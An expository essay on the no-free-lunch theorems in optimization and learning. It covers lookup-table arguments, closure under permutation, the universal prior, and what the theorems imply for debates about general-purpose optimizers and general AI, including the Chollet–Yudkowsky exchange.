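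A predictor of difficulty also has to be defined for a particular algorithm. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (He, Chen and Yao, 2012) studies simple evolutionary algorithms on classes of functions that all have the same optima. By the lemma above, such a class has a black-box complexity of one, but the paper shows that the easiest function in a class for one algorithm can be the hardest for another.

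## What does this mean for claims of a general-purpose optimizer?

Calling an optimizer general-purpose can mean that it beats its rivals across all possible problems, does well on the problems people actually have, or adapts its method to each new problem.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no optimizer can outperform another across all possible problems, because every algorithm has the same total performance over them. An optimizer can still do well on actual problems, but that depends on which problems those are, which the theorem doesn't cover. An optimizer that adapts is still a single algorithm in the sense used here, because its rule for changing methods is part of its lookup table. It can adapt well to one class of problems only if it adapts badly to others.

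### A match between algorithm and problems

Wolpert and Macready also explained what success consists of. The probability that algorithm a produces a given list of costs is

$$P(d^y_m \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a)\,P(f).$$

This sum is an inner product. It multiplies the matching entries of two rows of numbers, each with one entry per cost function, and adds the results. One row describes what the algorithm does on each function, and the other is the prior P(f). All the information about the world is in the prior, which doesn't depend on the algorithm. Expected performance has the same form, with the algorithm's average score on each function in place of the probability.

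With two candidates, A and B, the algorithm that starts at A finds a 0 immediately on $f_1$ and $f_2$, so its row is (1, 1, 0, 0). The row for the algorithm that starts at B is (1, 0, 1, 0). If the four functions have probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, starting at A succeeds immediately with probability 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and starting at B with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Under a uniform prior, both probabilities are 0.5.

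Each row contains two 1s. The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that, for any given list of costs, every deterministic algorithm has the same number of 1s in its row. If we picture the rows as arrows, they all have the same length and make the same angle with the arrow for the uniform prior, so they lie on a cone around it. An algorithm does well when its arrow leans towards the actual prior.

The formula is more useful for explaining why an algorithm succeeds than for designing one. Wolpert and Macready suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms that match the instances researchers care about, although the distribution of those instances is hard to write down. Even when P(f) is specified, finding the best algorithm for it is often difficult.

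### Choosing between methods during a run

Many practical optimizers try several methods and put more effort into whichever is doing best. Wolpert and Macready analysed a simple version of this. Two algorithms each make m evaluations of the same cost function, and a "choosing procedure" then uses both samples to select which algorithm to continue. A rational procedure keeps the algorithm that has found the lower cost, while an irrational one keeps the other.

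Wolpert and Macready proved that the two procedures do equally well in the rest of the search, on average over all pairs of algorithms. Theorem 10 of their 1997 article establishes this for any two fixed samples, averaging over the algorithms that produce them, and Theorem 11 also averages over the samples. Because the result holds for every cost function, no assumption about P(f) alone can justify the rational procedure.

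The lookup tables again explain why. On the slope with eight candidates and costs from 0 to 7, suppose one algorithm has found the costs 5, 4 and 3 and seems to be heading down, while another has found 5, 6 and 7. The entries a table has already used don't restrict its next one. Among all the tables that begin with 5, 4 and 3, each of the five untried candidates, including the optimum, comes next in one fifth of them. The same is true of the tables that begin with 5, 6 and 7, so the chance of finding the optimum on the next evaluation is 1/5 either way.

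However, almost none of these tables follow a pattern. Hill descending applies the same rule at every step, so its first three moves help to predict its fourth. Wolpert and Macready concluded that a sensible choosing procedure needs assumptions about the algorithms as well as about P(f). They did not know which set of algorithms would make the rational procedure better. A related result on learning from examples suggested that the irrational procedure often performs better when all the algorithms being considered match P(f) well.

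An optimizer that selects its own methods assumes that each method will continue to behave as it has so far, and that the rest of the problem resembles the part already searched. Both assumptions can be wrong. For example, hill descending may do better at first and then get stuck in a local minimum, while a slower method keeps improving.

Wolpert makes the same point about machine learning. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose a learning method, sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. The two perform equally on unseen cases when averaged over all functions to be learned. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct cases where anti-cross-validation performs better, or to imagine a scientist preferring it. The preference for cross-validation must reflect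 some prior, but one that is very hard to express mathematically.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, calculated how reliable cross-validation is. Someone who uses 20,000 set-aside examples to choose among 100 million models can be more than 99% sure that the chosen model's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those 20,000. This is compatible with Wolpert's result. If the labels were random, the guarantee would still hold, but every model would do about as well as guessing, so choosing among them would gain nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. This is less certain for an optimizer, which is designed to move into parts of the search space it has not sampled.

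### Are real problems different?

The main objection to applying the theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from the set of all cost functions. Whether this matters depends on whether the set of problems is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the costs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. This is Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie between optimizers.

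Sets of functions that are closed under permutation are rare. With four candidates and two costs, there are 16 functions, which form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of those are closed under permutation. The share falls extremely fast as the search space grows. But we can conclude little about practice from this count, because real classes of problems are not random sets of functions.

Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on neighbouring candidates. In most real problems, some candidates are close to each other, such as two trips that differ only in the order of two cities, and their costs can differ only by a limited amount. On the slope, neighbouring costs differ by 1, but a shuffle can put the 0 next to the 7. A class of functions that excludes such jumps therefore excludes shuffled versions of its own members, so it is not closed under permutation. Requiring every function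 to have fewer than the maximum possible number of local minima has the same effect.

When functions are not all equally likely, all algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if any two functions with the same cost histogram have the same probability. There are 40,320 ways to arrange the costs 0 to 7 along a row, and only two are steady slopes. For all algorithms to tie, each slope would have to be exactly as likely as each jumbled arrangement. Few people would believe that of the temperature along a metal rod, for example.

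When this condition fails, some algorithms must differ on some measure of performance, but the difference may be small, and the result does not identify the better algorithm. In reply to the objection, Wolpert writes that arguments for a non-uniform P(f) do not by themselves establish anything about which algorithm to use. In the example with two candidates, swapping the probabilities of $f_2$ and $f_3$ gives another non-uniform prior, under which starting at B wins by 0.7 to 0.3.

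Wolpert also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for priors, that all algorithms perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible priors. In the proof, expected performance is an inner product, a sum over functions f weighted by P(f). By symmetry, averaging over all priors gives every function the same weight.

The reply works against anyone who argues only that the world has structure. It is much weaker against someone who specifies the structure, for example that similar solutions usually have similar objective values, and chooses an algorithm that exploits it. The theorem about priors adds little to the reply, because treating all priors as equally plausible amounts to adopting the uniform prior again.

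Past experience alone cannot tell anyone what structure to expect in the next problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, with what they call a meta-no-free-lunch result. Suppose someone knows the whole function in each of many past problems. Among all possible sequences of problems that begin this way, every function comes next equally often. Past problems are therefore a guide to the next one only for someone who already expects some continuations more than others. This is a version of Hume's problem of induction. It applies to every conclusion drawn from experience, so it gives no special reason to distrust optimizers.

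*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) answers the objection about real problems differently, by proving a limit on the share of problems on which an algorithm can do well. Here, a problem is a set of targets and a source of information about them, which may be misleading. If the targets make up a fraction p of the search space, an algorithm can achieve an average success rate of q per evaluation on at most p/q of the problems. With one target among a million candidates, it can reach a 1% success rate on at most one problem in 10,000.

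Montañez correctly points out that this limit holds whatever the real distribution of problems is. But the limit counts each possible problem once, and the one in 10,000 that are favourable could make up nearly all the problems that occur in practice. Montañez accepts that success requires a bias of this kind.

### A prior that favours simple functions

A prior can favour simple functions in general, without naming any particular kind of problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, given the search space and the possible costs. The universal prior, which dates back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, makes P(f) proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. A computer that ran random coin flips as programs would output functions with roughly these probabilities.

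Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that algorithms do not all perform equally well under this prior once the search space is large enough. Their proof compares two needle-in-a-haystack functions that differ only in the needle's position. If the needle is the first candidate, a program of fixed length can describe the function however large the search space is. For most other positions, the program also needs about $\log_2 |X|$ bits to specify the needle's position. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for equal performance fails.

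The advantage turns out to be small in very large search spaces, and needles are again the reason. In a space of a million candidates it takes about 20 bits to give a needle's position, whereas a typical function with two possible costs takes about a million bits to describe. Needles are therefore simple, and the universal prior gives each of them a probability of at least $c/|X|$, where the constant c does not depend on the size of the search space. Since any algorithm needs $(|X|+1)/2$ evaluations on average when all positions are equally likely, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the best candidate is at least

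$$c\,\frac{|X|+1}{2}$$

for every algorithm. It grows in proportion to the search space, as it does for random search.

But c may be tiny, as Everitt and colleagues emphasize. They also give a bound for algorithms that a computer can run, with a constant of around $2^{-100}$ for an optimizer whose description takes 100 bits. In a space of $2^{100}$ candidates, that bound guarantees only that the search will take at least about one evaluation. Optimizers could therefore still differ greatly in practice.

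Simplicity is therefore an unreliable guide to how easy a function is to search. It is more useful for predicting sequences, where the universal prior is optimal in a certain sense. A predictor sees the next item regardless of its guess, but an optimizer has to decide where to look, and may have to choose between learning about the function and trying the candidate that currently seems best.

### The dispute over general AI

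In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could design ever better AIs and quickly leave humans far behind. One of his arguments was that general intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

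Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a long response. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but argues that it is irrelevant to a world as regular as ours. The example is a series of coin tosses. One method of prediction always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of

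$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after M heads and N tails, which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well as the fixed method on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person can do something further and spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

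If every possible series were equally likely, none of these methods would have an advantage, and a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another, though in the real world they are a very good one. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others on the kinds of problems our world produces, and notes that humans can function on the Moon although they did not evolve there.

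I think this is enough to answer Chollet's use of the theorem. It does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. Chollet's other arguments, about the role of the body, culture and environment in intelligence, do not depend on the theorem.

Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that neural networks, like the world, are biased towards simplicity. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small image-recognition network on the images. The network predicted well, even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. The probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained GPT-2 networks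 with random weights produced simple sequences more often than expected by chance.

They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of which biases to build into a model. That goes a little too far, since the theorems explain why a model needs some bias. The evidence for their conclusion also concerns learning from data, and the needles show that a bias towards simplicity helps less with search.

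*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) uses the theorem to argue that an AI able to do literally anything computable is not feasible. It discusses an objection by Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who say that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions. This is true, but little follows from it about what fraction of the problems that actually arise people can handle.

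They also restate the theorem as a point about energy, arguing that a system which spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, because the no-free-lunch theorem would apply equally to a machine with unlimited energy and computation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more narrowly that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks, stated or not.

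Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, now perform many tasks that once needed specialized systems, in vision, language and the analysis of tables. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate prediction under a universal prior, which would help explain this breadth. But Goldblum and colleagues also mention a 2024 finding that transformers failed on simple recursive problems, whose solutions are built from solutions to smaller versions of the same problem.

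The successes and failures neither confirm nor refute a theorem about the uniform average over all cost functions, because the tasks people care about are nothing like a uniform sample. A model could succeed at every task anyone gives it and still do no better than random search on that average, since nearly all the functions are patternless and nobody will ever need to optimize them. The theorem also does not explain the failures on recursive problems. Goldblum and colleagues link those failures to the limited computation a transformer uses on each input, and the theorem does not account for computation.

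Many tasks people give to AI models also fall outside Macready and Wolpert's setting, in which a searcher learns about a problem only by evaluating candidates. For example, a model can read the statement of a mathematical problem and reason about it. Inventing a new method for training neural networks is closer to their setting, because researchers often have to run a method to find out how well it works.
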